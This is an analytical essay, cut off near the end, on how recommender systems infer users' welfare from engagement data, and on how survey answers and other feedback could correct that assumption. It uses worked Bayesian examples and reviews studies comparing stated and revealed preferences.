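# Asking users about their experience to correct an AI system's assumptions about their welfare

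## What does a system assume about its users' welfare, and what would it mean to override that?

Recommender systems select and order what people see on social networks, video and music services, news sites and online shops. They seldom have direct evidence of whether a person is better off for having seen something. They have a record of her behaviour, such as which links she clicked, how long she watched a video and whether she came back the next day. Inferring her welfare, meaning how well things go for her, from that record requires an assumption, usually that people benefit from whatever they watch, click and return to. A chat assistant tuned towards replies that keep people talking rests on the same assumption.

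A system can also ask users directly, for example with a one-line question under a video ("Was this worth your time?"). The answers are another kind of evidence, which designers can use to correct or replace the system's assumption. To see how, it helps to know which part of the system contains the assumption, since often nobody wrote it down.

### How a feed gets its order

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2023) describes a simplified design whose features many commercial recommenders share. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. A fast, rough search then narrows a pool of possibly billions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand that might suit this user at this moment. The system predicts how the user would respond to each of these candidates, combines each candidate's predictions into a single score, and ranks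 the candidates by score. Many systems finally compare the top items with one another, for instance to avoid showing ten near-identical videos in a row.

The assumption about welfare enters with the score. A recommender typically computes it with a value formula, a weighted combination of predictions, which in its plainest form is a sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is a prediction about one user and one item, such as the probability that she will like it or the number of seconds she will watch, and each w is a weight. Designers traditionally set the weights by each behaviour's "presumed importance to the user", according to *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by a working group of recommender researchers and industry veterans. That presumption is the default prior, which is what the system assumes about a user's welfare before she has said anything.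 The word comes from Bayesian statistics, where a prior is the belief held before new evidence arrives, but a recommender need not store it as a probability.

Suppose a value formula awards one point per expected second of viewing and 20 points per like. Video A should hold the user for 50 seconds and has a 2% chance of a like, so it scores 50.4. Video B should hold her for 25 seconds and has a 30% chance of a like, so it scores 31 and ranks below A. The formula treats a like as worth 20 seconds of viewing, and a like would have to be worth about 90 seconds for B to overtake A. The formula also has no term for whether she is glad, ten minutes later, that she watched. Leaving a term out has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero, so the formula ranks videos as though regret did not matter.

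The engineers may not believe that longer viewing means greater benefit to users. Viewing time is a measure of engagement, which Stray and colleagues define as behaviours in the normal use of a platform that are "thought to correlate with value to the user, the platform, or other stakeholders". A firm that rewards viewing time because viewing sells advertising is making no claim about anybody's welfare. Its feed is still the same as if the firm believed that longer viewing benefited users more, so a system can act on a default prior that none of its makers hold.

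A system that uses machine learning still has a prior about its users' welfare. Moehring and colleagues describe designs in which a neural network produces the score directly, but the designers must first assign a value to each kind of past behaviour to create the labels the network learns from, and the prior is in those labels. X claims to have removed every hand-engineered feature from its For You feed, but by its own description the final score is still a weighted combination of predicted engagements. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* lists time spent on a post among the things that count, and explains that "Longer viewing time signals stronger interest." This is an outsider's reading of X's ranking, so it is weaker evidence than X's own documents. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, an earlier formula, used when X was still Twitter, apparently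 did not predict time spent on a post and put a high weight on the chance of negative feedback such as "not interested in this tweet". If both readings are right, the service has used two rather different assumptions about what is good for the same people.

### The opposite default

Viewing time alone is poor evidence of a user's welfare. In *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016) repeat an example from Neil Hunt's 2014 conference keynote: Netflix's key metric, people watching films, cannot distinguish a user who gets value from the service from one who is addicted to it. A designer worried by this could instead assume that heavy use is harmful unless the user says otherwise.

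A woman might watch an hour of short videos every night from eleven to midnight. Two systems with identical evidence about her, neither of which has asked her anything, could treat that hour in opposite ways. Under the first default, the hour is a success. The system looks for more videos like the ones that held her attention, plays the next one automatically, and perhaps sends a notification at five to eleven. If she drops to half an hour, the system records a loss. Under the opposite default, the same hour is a warning sign. The system shows a break screen after twenty minutes, stops evening notifications, and ranks down the videos she finds hardest to leave. It treats the drop to half an hour as progress.

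If she says that this is how she unwinds and she is glad of it, the first system carries on as before, while the second has reason to remove its break screen. If she says that she keeps meaning to be asleep by eleven, the first system has to change. The default therefore determines which users have to speak up and how the system treats those who stay silent.

Regulators have moved towards the second default, at least for some users. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the European Commission said TikTok had disregarded indicators of compulsive use, including the time minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it. It proposed screen-time breaks, including during the night. In November 2026, Engadget reported in *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules* that the Commission had also said TikTok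 should stop using viewing time to choose videos and should rely more on explicit preferences. TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate". Both findings are preliminary, and they concern the company's legal duties, so they provide little evidence about how any particular night-time viewer is faring.

A more modest approach is to admit ignorance and do less. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) proposes that when the benefit to a user is uncertain or probably negative, a recommender should either leave the choice to her without making a recommendation, or prefer conservative suggestions that are less likely to leave her worse off. Similarly, Moehring and colleagues propose that a platform with too little information about what serves minors in the long term should fall back on a feed without personalisation. For the woman with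 the nightly hour, doing less might mean using neither autoplay nor a break screen.

### What "better off" could mean

Economists call a preference revealed if it is inferred from what a person does, and stated if she reports it, whether or not anyone asked. Stafford, in *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, illustrates the difference with the music he says he likes and the record of what he actually plays. Economists have tended to trust revealed preferences. On a platform, clicks and viewing time are used to estimate revealed preferences, while survey answers and settings are stated preferences. The two can conflict, and neither is the same as welfare. *What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want?* (2022), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI about an article by Luke Thorburn, Jonathan Stray and Pri Bengani, says that watching people's choices cannot tell us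 what they want or what is best for them.

What welfare consists in is an old philosophical dispute, and three answers matter for a system that asks questions.

On the experience account, a life goes well to the extent that it feels good to the person living it. So the nightly hour benefits the woman if its pleasure or rest outweighs any effect of the lost sleep on how she feels the next day.

On the preference account, things go well for a user when she gets what she wants, pleasant or not, so watching something she wanted to watch counts as good for her. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, find this account behind the standard justification for recommenders, that they estimate users' preferences and so find items that are good for them. They consider that justification defective because the field has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare relate. *Beyond Preferences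 in AI Alignment* identifies a similar outlook in work on AI systems generally and calls it "preferentist". The classic worry about the preference account is that people can want things that do them no good. Philosophy Now's *Preference Satisfaction and the Good* gives the example of a severely depressed person who wants above all to stay in bed and be left alone.

The third account looks to reflective endorsement, a person's approval of an experience or choice after time and thought. Ashton and Franklin (2022) use the term meta-preferences for preferences about one's own preferences. Somebody who enjoys a film but wishes she didn't has a guilty pleasure, a real preference that she does not endorse. This account could be treated as a version of the preference account that counts only considered preferences. The restriction matters a lot, though, because a tap on a smiley thirty seconds after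 a video is a stated preference but hardly a considered one.

Besides these three, there is Amartya Sen's capabilities approach, which the Tech Policy Press essay *It's time to rethink the assumptions* recommends to platform designers. Sen rejects defining welfare as the satisfaction of preferences, and he holds that observable behaviour shows only part of what a person is capable of.

A designer who asks users about their welfare has to pick an account of it, knowingly or not, because each account calls for a different question. "How do you feel?" suits the first account, and "Was this what you wanted?" suits the second. The third needs a question like "Looking back over the month, are you glad you spent the time this way?" The woman could honestly answer that she feels good and got what she wanted, but isn't glad she spent the time this way.

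### From watching to asking

Ekstrand and Willemsen made one of the early calls for recommenders to use what people say as well as what they do. They criticised the field for habitually ignoring what people say whenever the two disagree. They granted that behavioural data is plentiful and very good at predicting further behaviour, but argued that sales, click-through rates and engagement are value judgements about what a good recommendation is, and that users should have a say in those judgements.

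In 2019 Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon argued in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* that popular recommenders optimise metrics that are easy to measure but only weakly correlated with what users care about. They called for research into systems that serve a user's "extrapolated volition", meaning what she would want if she had more information and more time to deliberate. They suggested, for example, that once a month a system could show her how her time was divided between, say, politics, sport and entertainment, let her set the division she would like, and shift its recommendations towards it. They estimated that existing recommenders cause the loss of a million quality-adjusted life years a year, assuming a 1% loss of wellbeing across some 100 million person-years of use. Vendrov said he had very low confidence in the figures, and according to a note added in 2021, the evidence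 for concrete harms from recommenders is weak. Their larger motive was to practise for aligning far more capable AI. They also recognised that an objective that lets a company reduce users' anger would let it increase that anger too.

A 2020 workshop paper by Stray, Steven Adler and Dylan Hadfield-Menell linked recommender systems to AI alignment, the study of how to make an AI system act on the values of those it serves. The later version, *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021), describes how platforms have fixed problems such as clickbait: staff notice a problem, have people label examples, train a model on the labels and adjust the ranking. The paper calls this process reactive and biased towards problems that designers happen to see. It proposes that recommenders learn values from users through continuing interaction, and that platforms ask for informed,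 retrospective judgements, for example by having a user reflect on a summary of her month before she rates it. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) returns to the idea, with ratings collected a few days later and occasional longer interviews, but acknowledges that people may struggle to judge in retrospect what was useful to them.

All these proposals involve the same four steps, and each can go wrong separately. First, the system asks a question. At ten past midnight, the woman sees "Are you glad you spent the last hour here?" and taps "no". Second, it interprets her answer, which could be about these videos, the length of the session, the late hour, or a bad day at work. Third, it revises its inferred welfare for her, the running estimate of how she is doing that combines her behaviour, her answers and any other information it has. How far one tap should move that estimate is a calculation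 that depends partly on how reliable such taps are. Fourth, it acts on the revised estimate or fails to do so.

An override is a revision large enough to reverse what the system would have done under the default prior. Much feedback falls short of that. If her "no" leads the system to swap some dance clips for cooking clips while autoplay still runs past midnight, the system has changed its estimate of her tastes but not its assumption about late-night viewing. Feedback can also fail to register at all, and the Commission's example is TikTok's "Not interested" button. According to Qazinform's *TikTok accused of trapping users in harmful content loops* (2026), the Commission says the algorithm puts viewing time ahead of explicit preferences, which would let viewing time outweigh even a clearly stated preference.

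Users' answers can change the default for everyone as well as their own feeds. Suppose a million people watch late at night, a thousand of them answer the question, and seven hundred say they regret the hour. The platform could leave the other 999,000 feeds as they are, or it could conclude that its default assumption was wrong and stop counting late viewing as a benefit for people who never answered. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) considers such extrapolation a reasonable alternative when a user's own answers are missing, because it still starts from information that users supplied, "albeit not all users". A platform can extrapolate crudely, by applying one new weight to everyone, or individually, by using a survey prediction model to estimate what each person who didn't answer would have said.

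Changing the default requires more evidence than overriding it for one user, because the new default applies to people who may differ from those who answered. It also introduces new mistakes. A woman whose hour of late-night use is the best part of her day may now be shown a break screen because other people regretted their late-night use, and she will need her own override to remove it.

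## When do behaviour and answers diverge, and which is the better guide to welfare?

A platform that treats viewing time as a sign of benefit will often be right, because people mostly watch things they like. To know when it will be wrong, we need to explain how people can keep watching things they don't want to watch. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of this. The platform in the model aims only to make its users happy, so any harm it does comes from misreading their behaviour.

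### Watching more than one wants

Kleinberg and colleagues begin with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. Her host might conclude that she loves them and refill the bowl. But she might be hoping he takes it away, even though she would eat more if he refilled it. If she had been eating salad, he could refill the bowl without worrying.

In the model, each user has an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a deliberate self, which looks ahead (the paper calls them system 1 and system 2). The user sees a stream of items, such as short videos. Each item has a probability p of appealing to the impulsive self, and when it does, the user automatically goes on to the next one. Otherwise the deliberate self decides whether to stay. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the moreishness of the content.

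While the deliberate self is still interested in a session, each video is worth v to it on average. After each video, its interest continues with probability q, called the span. Otherwise it has had enough, and further videos are worth nothing to it. W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing, such as sleeping, which she gives up for each video she watches. The model treats the deliberate self's preferences as the user's real ones, so her utility is what the deliberate self gains, minus W per video.

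A session then has two phases. In the first she still wants to be there. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) videos on average, and she gains v − W from each. In the second she has had enough, but the impulsive self carries on for another p/(1 − p) videos on average, each of which costs her W. Adding the phases together gives:

expected videos = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

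If the expected utility is negative, the deliberate self foresees this and the user never opens the app.

Suppose v is 2, W is 1, q is 0.8 and p is 0.5. On average, the user watches five videos she wants, gaining 1 from each, and then one she doesn't, losing 1. The platform tries two changes to her feed. One adds clips that end on a cliffhanger, which raises p to 0.75. The other adds subjects that hold her interest longer, which raises q to 6/7 and leaves p unchanged.

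| Feed | p | q | Expected videos | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| With cliffhangers | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| With more lasting interest | 0.5 | 6/7 | 8 | 6 |

The cliffhangers and the better subjects each lengthen her session from six videos to eight. The cliffhangers halve her utility and the better subjects raise it by half, but a platform's data won't show this difference if it records only session length.

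If the platform takes the longer sessions as encouragement and keeps adding cliffhangers, her viewing rises to ten videos at p = 5/6, where her utility is zero. Slightly beyond that point, she stops opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in general, when only moreishness varies, the feed people watch most gives them no net benefit. Engagement would climb steadily until the user quit without warning, which the paper compares to going "cold turkey".

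Moreishness isn't always bad in the model, since videos that hook people may also be more enjoyable. If the value of each video in the example rose from 2 towards 3 as p rose from 0 towards 1, her utility would peak at a p of about 0.55. Viewing time would keep rising until p reached about 0.9, so it would be a good guide to her welfare up to about 0.55 and a bad one between there and 0.9.

Viewing time can also mislead when users stay in control. Suppose p is zero and a user wants to learn how to fix a tap. A good set of tutorials has a v of 2 and a q of 0.8, so she watches five videos and gains 5. A padded set has a v of 1.4 and a q of 0.9, so she watches ten and gains 4. Kleinberg and colleagues show that whenever the most-watched feed is worse for the user than the best available one, it either is more moreish or has a longer span and a lower value. If nothing on offer is very moreish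 and everything has about the same value, maximising viewing time comes close to maximising utility.

Asking users can provide information missing from the session log. If the user in the cliffhanger case says she wanted to watch five videos and the log shows eight, the three extra videos equal p/(1 − p), so p is 0.75. The platform now knows which kind of feed it has. However, Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimising unwanted viewing, because it is also zero for a person who never opens the app.

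The model shows how behaviour could mislead a well-meaning platform, but it can't show how often this happens. It also gives no weight to what the impulsive self enjoys. That fits an account of welfare based on reflective endorsement better than one based on how life feels. Under the second, a few unplanned but delightful videos would add to the user's welfare.

### How far apart the two signals are

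How much behaviour and answers disagree depends a great deal on how one counts disagreement. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, compared the categories that users of a mobile news app had selected as interests with the articles they opened over six months. For 77% of 698 users, the category they clicked most was among their stated interests.

Much of this agreement would be expected by chance. Because 69% of all clicks fell into a single category, even a carelessly chosen list would often include a user's favourite. When Park gave users one another's lists, the figure was still 62%. With random lists of the same size, weighted by how common each category was, it was 55%. Users' own answers therefore added about 15 to 22 percentage points.

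Park's stricter measure, the Jaccard index, divides the number of categories that two lists share by the number that appear on either. Someone who selects politics, business, science and health, but mostly opens articles on politics, crime and celebrities, scores 0.17, because the two lists share one category out of six. The average in the app was 0.23, compared with 0.16 for shuffled lists. Sparse click data explains part of the mismatch. The third of users whose clicks diverged most from their stated interests had a median of two clicks, and among users with at least five clicks the average rose to 0.30.

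How people reached an article also mattered. Headline modules supplied 65% of clicks, and those clicks matched users' profiles less well than clicks made through category tabs. This may be because opening a science tab is more deliberate than tapping a headline, although a click made through a category tab is also bound to land in that category. Park's audit measures only how well clicks agree with profiles. Nobody asked readers whether they were glad they had opened the articles.

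*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) compared how Americans aged 18 to 24 reacted to posts with what they said they wanted to see. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to sources with high reliability ratings, but engaged with them no more than with unreliable ones. One participant recalled liking a single conspiracy post and then getting a flood of similar ones.

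This design can't show how common the gap is, because Kim and colleagues deliberately excluded the four people who showed none, and their final sample was 20. They also set a low bar, counting a gap whenever someone engaged with low-quality news after giving that type of content one coin or less. An equal split of ten coins among eight posts would give each 1.25, so one coin is weak evidence of wanting to avoid something. This study, too, compares signals, with an outside rating of quality added, and doesn't measure the participants' welfare.

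The best evidence on where behaviour and answers diverge comes from Twitter. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited the platform's ranking in February 2023. They recruited 806 users and, for each one, collected the top ten tweets from the user's engagement-ranked timeline and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then judged all the tweets in random order, so a tweet's position didn't reveal which timeline it came from. For each tweet, they said whether they wanted to see others like it, how it made them feel and, if it was political, how they felt about the other side after reading it.

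Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the service with the engagement-ranked timeline, so by that measure it was clearly better than the chronological one. But when users were asked, they rated its tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones, and its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. A standard deviation measures how widely ratings typically vary.

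Those political tweets expressed more anger than the ones in the chronological timeline (by 0.75 standard deviations) and made readers angrier (by 0.37). They also left users feeling worse about their political opponents. Across political and other tweets together, readers reported feeling happier with the ranking, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had predicted that it would make readers happier and reduce the other three emotions, on the theory that people return to what makes them feel good.

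The comparison timeline contained only accounts that users had chosen to follow, so those choices can't explain the difference. The ranking added anger that users had not asked for, either through the accounts they followed or in their ratings of individual tweets. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally, and they rated tweets in a survey instead of scrolling past them. The audit measured satisfaction with single tweets and feelings just after reading them. Those feelings bear on welfare if welfare consists in experience, but even then the result is mixed, because the ranking made people both angrier and happier.

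### What changes when a system follows the answers

Milli and colleagues also tested a timeline built from users' answers. They scored each of the roughly twenty tweets a user had judged as 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" or −1 for "no", and kept the ten with the highest scores. Users necessarily preferred this timeline, since their own answers had produced it. More informatively, it also contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's, and made readers feel happier and less angry, sad and anxious.

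The new timeline was less partisan and less hostile, but almost entirely because it showed readers fewer tweets from their political opponents and less abuse of their own side. Abuse of their opponents stayed at about the same level. The timeline also did not differ significantly from Twitter's in how it left readers feeling about either side. A feed that users prefer might therefore disappoint someone who cares about healthy public debate.

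Milli and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, who defined groups by race or religion. In that study, ranking by engagement showed people more of their own group than ranking by stated preference did. People may still endorse favouring their own political side on reflection, in which case asking them will not remove this favouritism.

The side effect may be easy to reduce. Many tweets had equal scores, and Milli and colleagues had broken these ties at random. When they broke them in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell greatly and users did not see more tweets from their own side. The small pool also limits the conclusions. It held about twenty tweets, half of them selected for engagement, so it may have contained few civil posts from opponents.

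The young adults in Kim and colleagues' interviews produced feeds with a more even political mix. Each participant arranged fifteen posts into a feed for an imaginary user, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist, then compared it with the same posts ranked by their original engagement. The participants' feeds resembled the engagement ranking less than random orderings did (Cohen's d = −0.669, a medium-sized difference). Participants favoured reliable sources, and their feeds exposed the imaginary user to a similar range of political views as the engagement ranking did. But the researchers had balanced the fifteen posts in advance, and people may choose more even-handedly for an imaginary stranger than for themselves. Participants also found their own feeds more satisfying, but it is hard to tell how much of that satisfaction came from having made them.

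A randomised trial by Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, addresses welfare more directly. The researchers first asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 news articles and how much they would ideally want to read it. They used these answers to train models to predict both preferences for ten of the articles from a person's reactions to the other 42.

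In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to the 42 articles and were then recommended one of the remaining ten. Each participant was randomly assigned to receive the article the models predicted they would actually want most, the one they would ideally want most, or one chosen at random from the ten. Both kinds of tailored recommendation beat the random ones on every measure. Khambatta and colleagues then compared the two tailored kinds among the 2,504 participants for whom these recommendations differed. The figures below are averages on seven-point scales, except in the first and last rows.

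| Outcome | Fitted to actual preferences | Fitted to ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for having read it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Likely to use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay for the service each month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

The ideal-preference model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the actual-preference model was more likely to recommend an article about a celebrity paternity scandal. Readers enjoyed the ideal-preference recommendations half a point less but felt better off after reading them. The lower enjoyment is a real loss if welfare consists of experience, but the ideal-preference recommendations did better if welfare depends on what people endorse on reflection. The paper's title says that users were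 better off, but the trial measured whether they thought they were, and someone can feel better off after reading about savings accounts without ever opening one.

The trial's design makes the result less relevant to live platforms than it may seem. Everyone had to read the recommended article, including those who would have preferred another. The pattern was much the same among people who had chosen the article freely, but a real service can't make people read what they ideally want to read. The "actual" preferences were also answers to a question rather than records of what people did when left alone, so the trial compared two kinds of stated preference. Khambatta and colleagues had picked the ten articles partly because the two kinds diverged on them.

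How a system asks also matters. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants who were interviewed about their wishes preferred the resulting feed to a baseline 48% of the time and the baseline 29% of the time. Among those who specified their wishes through a structured manual process, the split was 33% to 28%, too close to distinguish from no preference. Participants were judging their satisfaction with a feed, but the results suggest that following people's answers may sometimes work poorly because of how they had to give them.

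### The case for trusting behaviour

People who build recommenders have good reasons to rely on behaviour. In a comment on Vendrov and Nixon's essay, someone who worked on Netflix's recommender wrote that only a small fraction of Netflix users rate anything. The commenter added that each app is a tiny part of a person's day and most people won't put effort into improving it, so controls and customisation often fail because nobody uses them.

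Behavioural data is plentiful. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) drew on an experiment with 8.5 million Netflix users, in which better recommendations increased engagement and users' reliance on them, and moved viewing from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles. A survey would struggle to detect such a shift across so many titles. The result is evidence that the recommendations were better at finding things people would play, but it doesn't show whether people were better off for playing them.

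People also give something up when they make a choice, which they usually don't do when they answer a question. A subscriber gives up money every month and an evening whenever she watches something. The Netflix employee gave the example of people who say they like uplifting documentaries but watch reality crime shows. A subscriber who asks for documentaries gives up nothing by asking, and she may be describing the person she would like to be. Another commenter worried that a system trained on considered judgements would strip out "unvirtuous fun" and leave a service too dull to use. The lower enjoyment in Khambatta and colleagues' trial makes that worry more plausible.

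However, behaviour is much stronger evidence when it takes effort or money. When the next video starts by itself, watching it takes no effort, but stopping does. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the deliberate self decides whether to open the app but may not control whether the user watches a seventh video. Subscribing, searching for a title and coming back after a week away are better evidence of what someone wants than another thirty seconds of viewing. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) similarly suggests that observing behaviour over a longer period could move algorithms from what people want in the moment towards what they think they should choose.

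Deliberate behaviour can also support a complaint. One person who replied to the Netflix employee had been trying to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they made the person spend more time on the site than they wanted. That took effort, so someone who thinks behaviour is the better guide to welfare should give the attempt more weight than the hours of viewing it was meant to prevent.

The Netflix employee pointed out that the company earns its money from subscriptions, not viewing time, so if people pay for what they want, its interests ought to match theirs. This is a better argument than any based on viewing time, but it has limits. In the worked example, the user was still willing to open the app when p was 5/6 and her utility had fallen to zero. Her staying shows only that the service is no worse for her than going without it, and a different feed could still be far better. Even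 that holds only if she correctly judges what a session will be like. Someone who underestimates how long she will stay, or who forgets to cancel, can remain a customer even though the service makes her worse off.

The better guide depends on the material and on the kind of behaviour. For political posts on Twitter, where the ranking amplified anger and users rated the results lower, I would trust their answers over the time they spent. When someone searches for, pays for and finishes a film, their behaviour is decent evidence, and a vague wish for more documentaries doesn't outweigh it.

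The employee's hardest question was what to conclude if a service followed people's stated preferences and more of them cancelled. The number of cancellations can't distinguish between two possible explanations. People may have valued the documentaries less than they had claimed, in which case cancelling corrects their answer. Or they may have watched what they wanted to see, found that they no longer needed a nightly show, and been glad to have the money and the evenings back.

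A service could distinguish them by assigning users at random to the two rankings, following the users for several months, and then asking both those who left and those who stayed whether they were glad they did. Khambatta and colleagues' participants read a single article, and Milli and colleagues' users judged about twenty tweets at a sitting, so neither study could have detected this. Platforms already run randomised tests of their rankings and could add the later questions, though enough of the people who left would have to be willing to answer.

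## How much should an answer change the system's estimate?

The woman who watches an hour of videos each night has tapped "no" to say that she isn't glad she spent the time. How far her answer should move the system's estimate depends on how confident the system was beforehand and on how answers like hers tend to be inaccurate. If the system reversed its default after every answer, its policy would keep changing, but it would have no reason to ask if it never reversed the default at all.

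### Three answers against a default

Let b be the benefit to her of a typical evening's viewing, on a scale where zero means she would have been just as well off without it. Suppose the system's default prior for b is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of +0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Under this prior, the evenings probably do her good, but there is a 16% chance that they do her harm. Suppose also that each answer equals b plus a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.

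Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possible value of b once the answers are in:

P(b | answers) ∝ P(answers | b) × P(b)

A value of b gains probability if it makes her answers more likely than other values do. When the prior and the errors are both normal, the new estimate is a weighted average of the prior mean and the average answer. Each weight is a precision, which is one divided by the square of the standard deviation. The prior has a precision of 1/0.5² = 4 and each answer has a precision of 1, so the prior counts for as much as four answers. After n answers with an average of ȳ:

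estimate = (4 × 0.5 + n × ȳ) / (4 + n)

If her answers average −1, the estimate falls from 0.5 to (2 − 1)/5 = 0.2 after one answer, to 0 after two, and to −1/7, or about −0.14, after three. At 0.2, the system should still treat the evenings as good for her, but less so than before. At 0, it has no reason to prefer either course. The third answer makes the estimate negative, which reverses the default and produces an override.

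Designers have to supply both standard deviations, and the result is sensitive to them. If they assume that answers have an error of 3 instead of 1, the override happens at the nineteenth answer. If they keep the error at 1 but give the prior a standard deviation of 0.1, it happens at the fifty-first. Either setting could look like technical caution, so a platform that doesn't want to change its feed could use them to delay an override while still counting everyone's answers. It is better to estimate the standard deviations from data. For example, asking the same people the same question twice gives some idea of how much their answers vary by chance.

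### An error that all the answers share

Asking twice won't reveal an error that affects both answers. The wording of a question, the hour it appears, or the system's own behaviour could push every answer in the same direction. Suppose each answer now equals b plus a shared error c plus a random error of its own. The system doesn't know c, but knows that shared errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 1.

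When the system averages n answers, the random errors partly cancel and their variance shrinks to 1/n. The variance of the shared error stays at 1. The average answer therefore has a variance of 1 + 1/n and a precision of n/(n + 1), which never reaches 1. With answers that average −1, the estimate becomes:

estimate = (2 − n/(n + 1)) / (4 + n/(n + 1)) = (n + 2)/(5n + 4)

| Answers averaging −1 | Estimate with random error only | Estimate with a shared error as well |
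|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| 3 | −0.14 | 0.26 |
| 10 | −0.57 | 0.22 |
| 100 | −0.94 | 0.20 |
| Without limit | −1.00 | 0.20 |

The estimate never falls below 0.2, however many answers the system collects. A single answer without the shared error would have brought it to the same value. Averaging many answers removes random error because some are too high and others too low. But the shared error is in every answer, so the average settles on b + c, and more answers don't help the system tell how much of the −1 is b and how much is c.

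Overlooking the shared error makes a system too certain. After 100 answers, a system that assumes independent errors would estimate b at −0.94, with a standard deviation of about 0.1, while one that allows for the shared error would estimate it at +0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.45. A platform that wants to change its default for everyone faces the same problem, because averaging ten thousand answers doesn't remove an error they all share.

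Reducing the shared error helps more than collecting more answers. If the designers could check the survey against better evidence, such as long interviews, and halve the standard deviation of the shared error to 0.5, the fifth answer would produce an override. They could also ask several kinds of question. If each kind has its own shared error, unrelated to the others, then an endless number of answers to one kind counts for as much as a single answer with no shared error. Three such kinds, all averaging −1, would lower the estimate to −0.14.

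### Other behaviour as evidence

Users also respond by closing the app, switching off autoplay or pressing "not interested". Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show how a system could treat such signals in a common way. They write about robots that have to learn a reward function, a numerical score for how good each course of behaviour is for the person. They model feedback as a choice from a set of options, where each option stands for something the robot might do. The probability of choosing an option c is:

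P(c) = exp(β × reward of c) / sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options

The number β measures how reliably people choose what is best for them. When β is zero, they choose at random, and when it is high, they almost always choose the best option.

Suppose the woman can let autoplay run or switch it off. The system assumes that another half-hour is worth either +1 or −1 to her, with a 75% probability of +1, and that stopping is worth 0. If β is 1, she switches autoplay off with a probability of 27% when the half-hour would be good for her and 73% when it would be bad. Seeing her switch it off should therefore lower the system's probability of +1 from 75% to about 52%, which is nearly even. If β is 3, the same choice should lower it to about 13%, which is enough to override the default.

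A user's tap is evidence only because she could have done something else. Jeon and colleagues point out that when someone switches off a robot in a panic, the robot should not only stop but also infer that what it was about to do had a very low reward, since the person could have left it running. They also warn that the system may be wrong about which options the person had in mind. If a platform hides the autoplay switch three menus deep, a user who leaves autoplay on may not know she can turn it off, so leaving it on is weak evidence that she wants it.

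A system also shouldn't always take feedback literally. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded and punished a robot according to how well it did relative to their expectations. Similarly, a viewer who gives a thumbs-down to a video from her favourite channel might mean that it was poor by that channel's standards, and she may still prefer it to most of what the feed would otherwise show her. The type of response she chooses is also informative, because someone who turns off recommendations could have skipped the video instead.

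Survey ratings fit this scheme less easily. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies it to six kinds of feedback, including ratings. But two stars and four stars are ratings of the same video, so a difference in reward between the options can't explain why a user chose two. The system also needs an assumption about how people use the scale, such as the earlier assumption that an answer equals the benefit plus an error.

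Jeon and colleagues combine several signals by multiplying their probabilities. This is correct if the signals are independent once the reward is fixed, but a shared error makes them dependent. If the woman is in a bad mood at midnight, she may answer "no" and also switch off autoplay, and multiplying the two probabilities then counts her mood twice.

### When a question is worth its cost

Questions take up users' time, so a question is worth asking only if the answer might change what the system does. In the original example, without a shared error, the system will carry on as before unless its estimate falls below zero. Before asking, it can calculate how likely an answer is to lower the estimate that far.

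After one answer y, the estimate will be (2 + y)/5. Given the system's uncertainty about both b and the error, y has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. The new estimate therefore has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of √1.25/5, or about 0.224. Zero is 2.24 standard deviations below that mean, so the estimate has about a 1.3% chance of being negative. In those cases it averages 0.08 below zero, so the woman gains an average of 0.08 when the system changes course. Her expected gain from the answer is 0.013 × 0.08, or about 0.001 per evening.

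The exact formula uses s for the standard deviation of the future estimate and u for the distance to zero in standard deviations. φ(u) is the height of the standard normal curve at u, and 1 − Φ(u) is the area under the curve beyond it:

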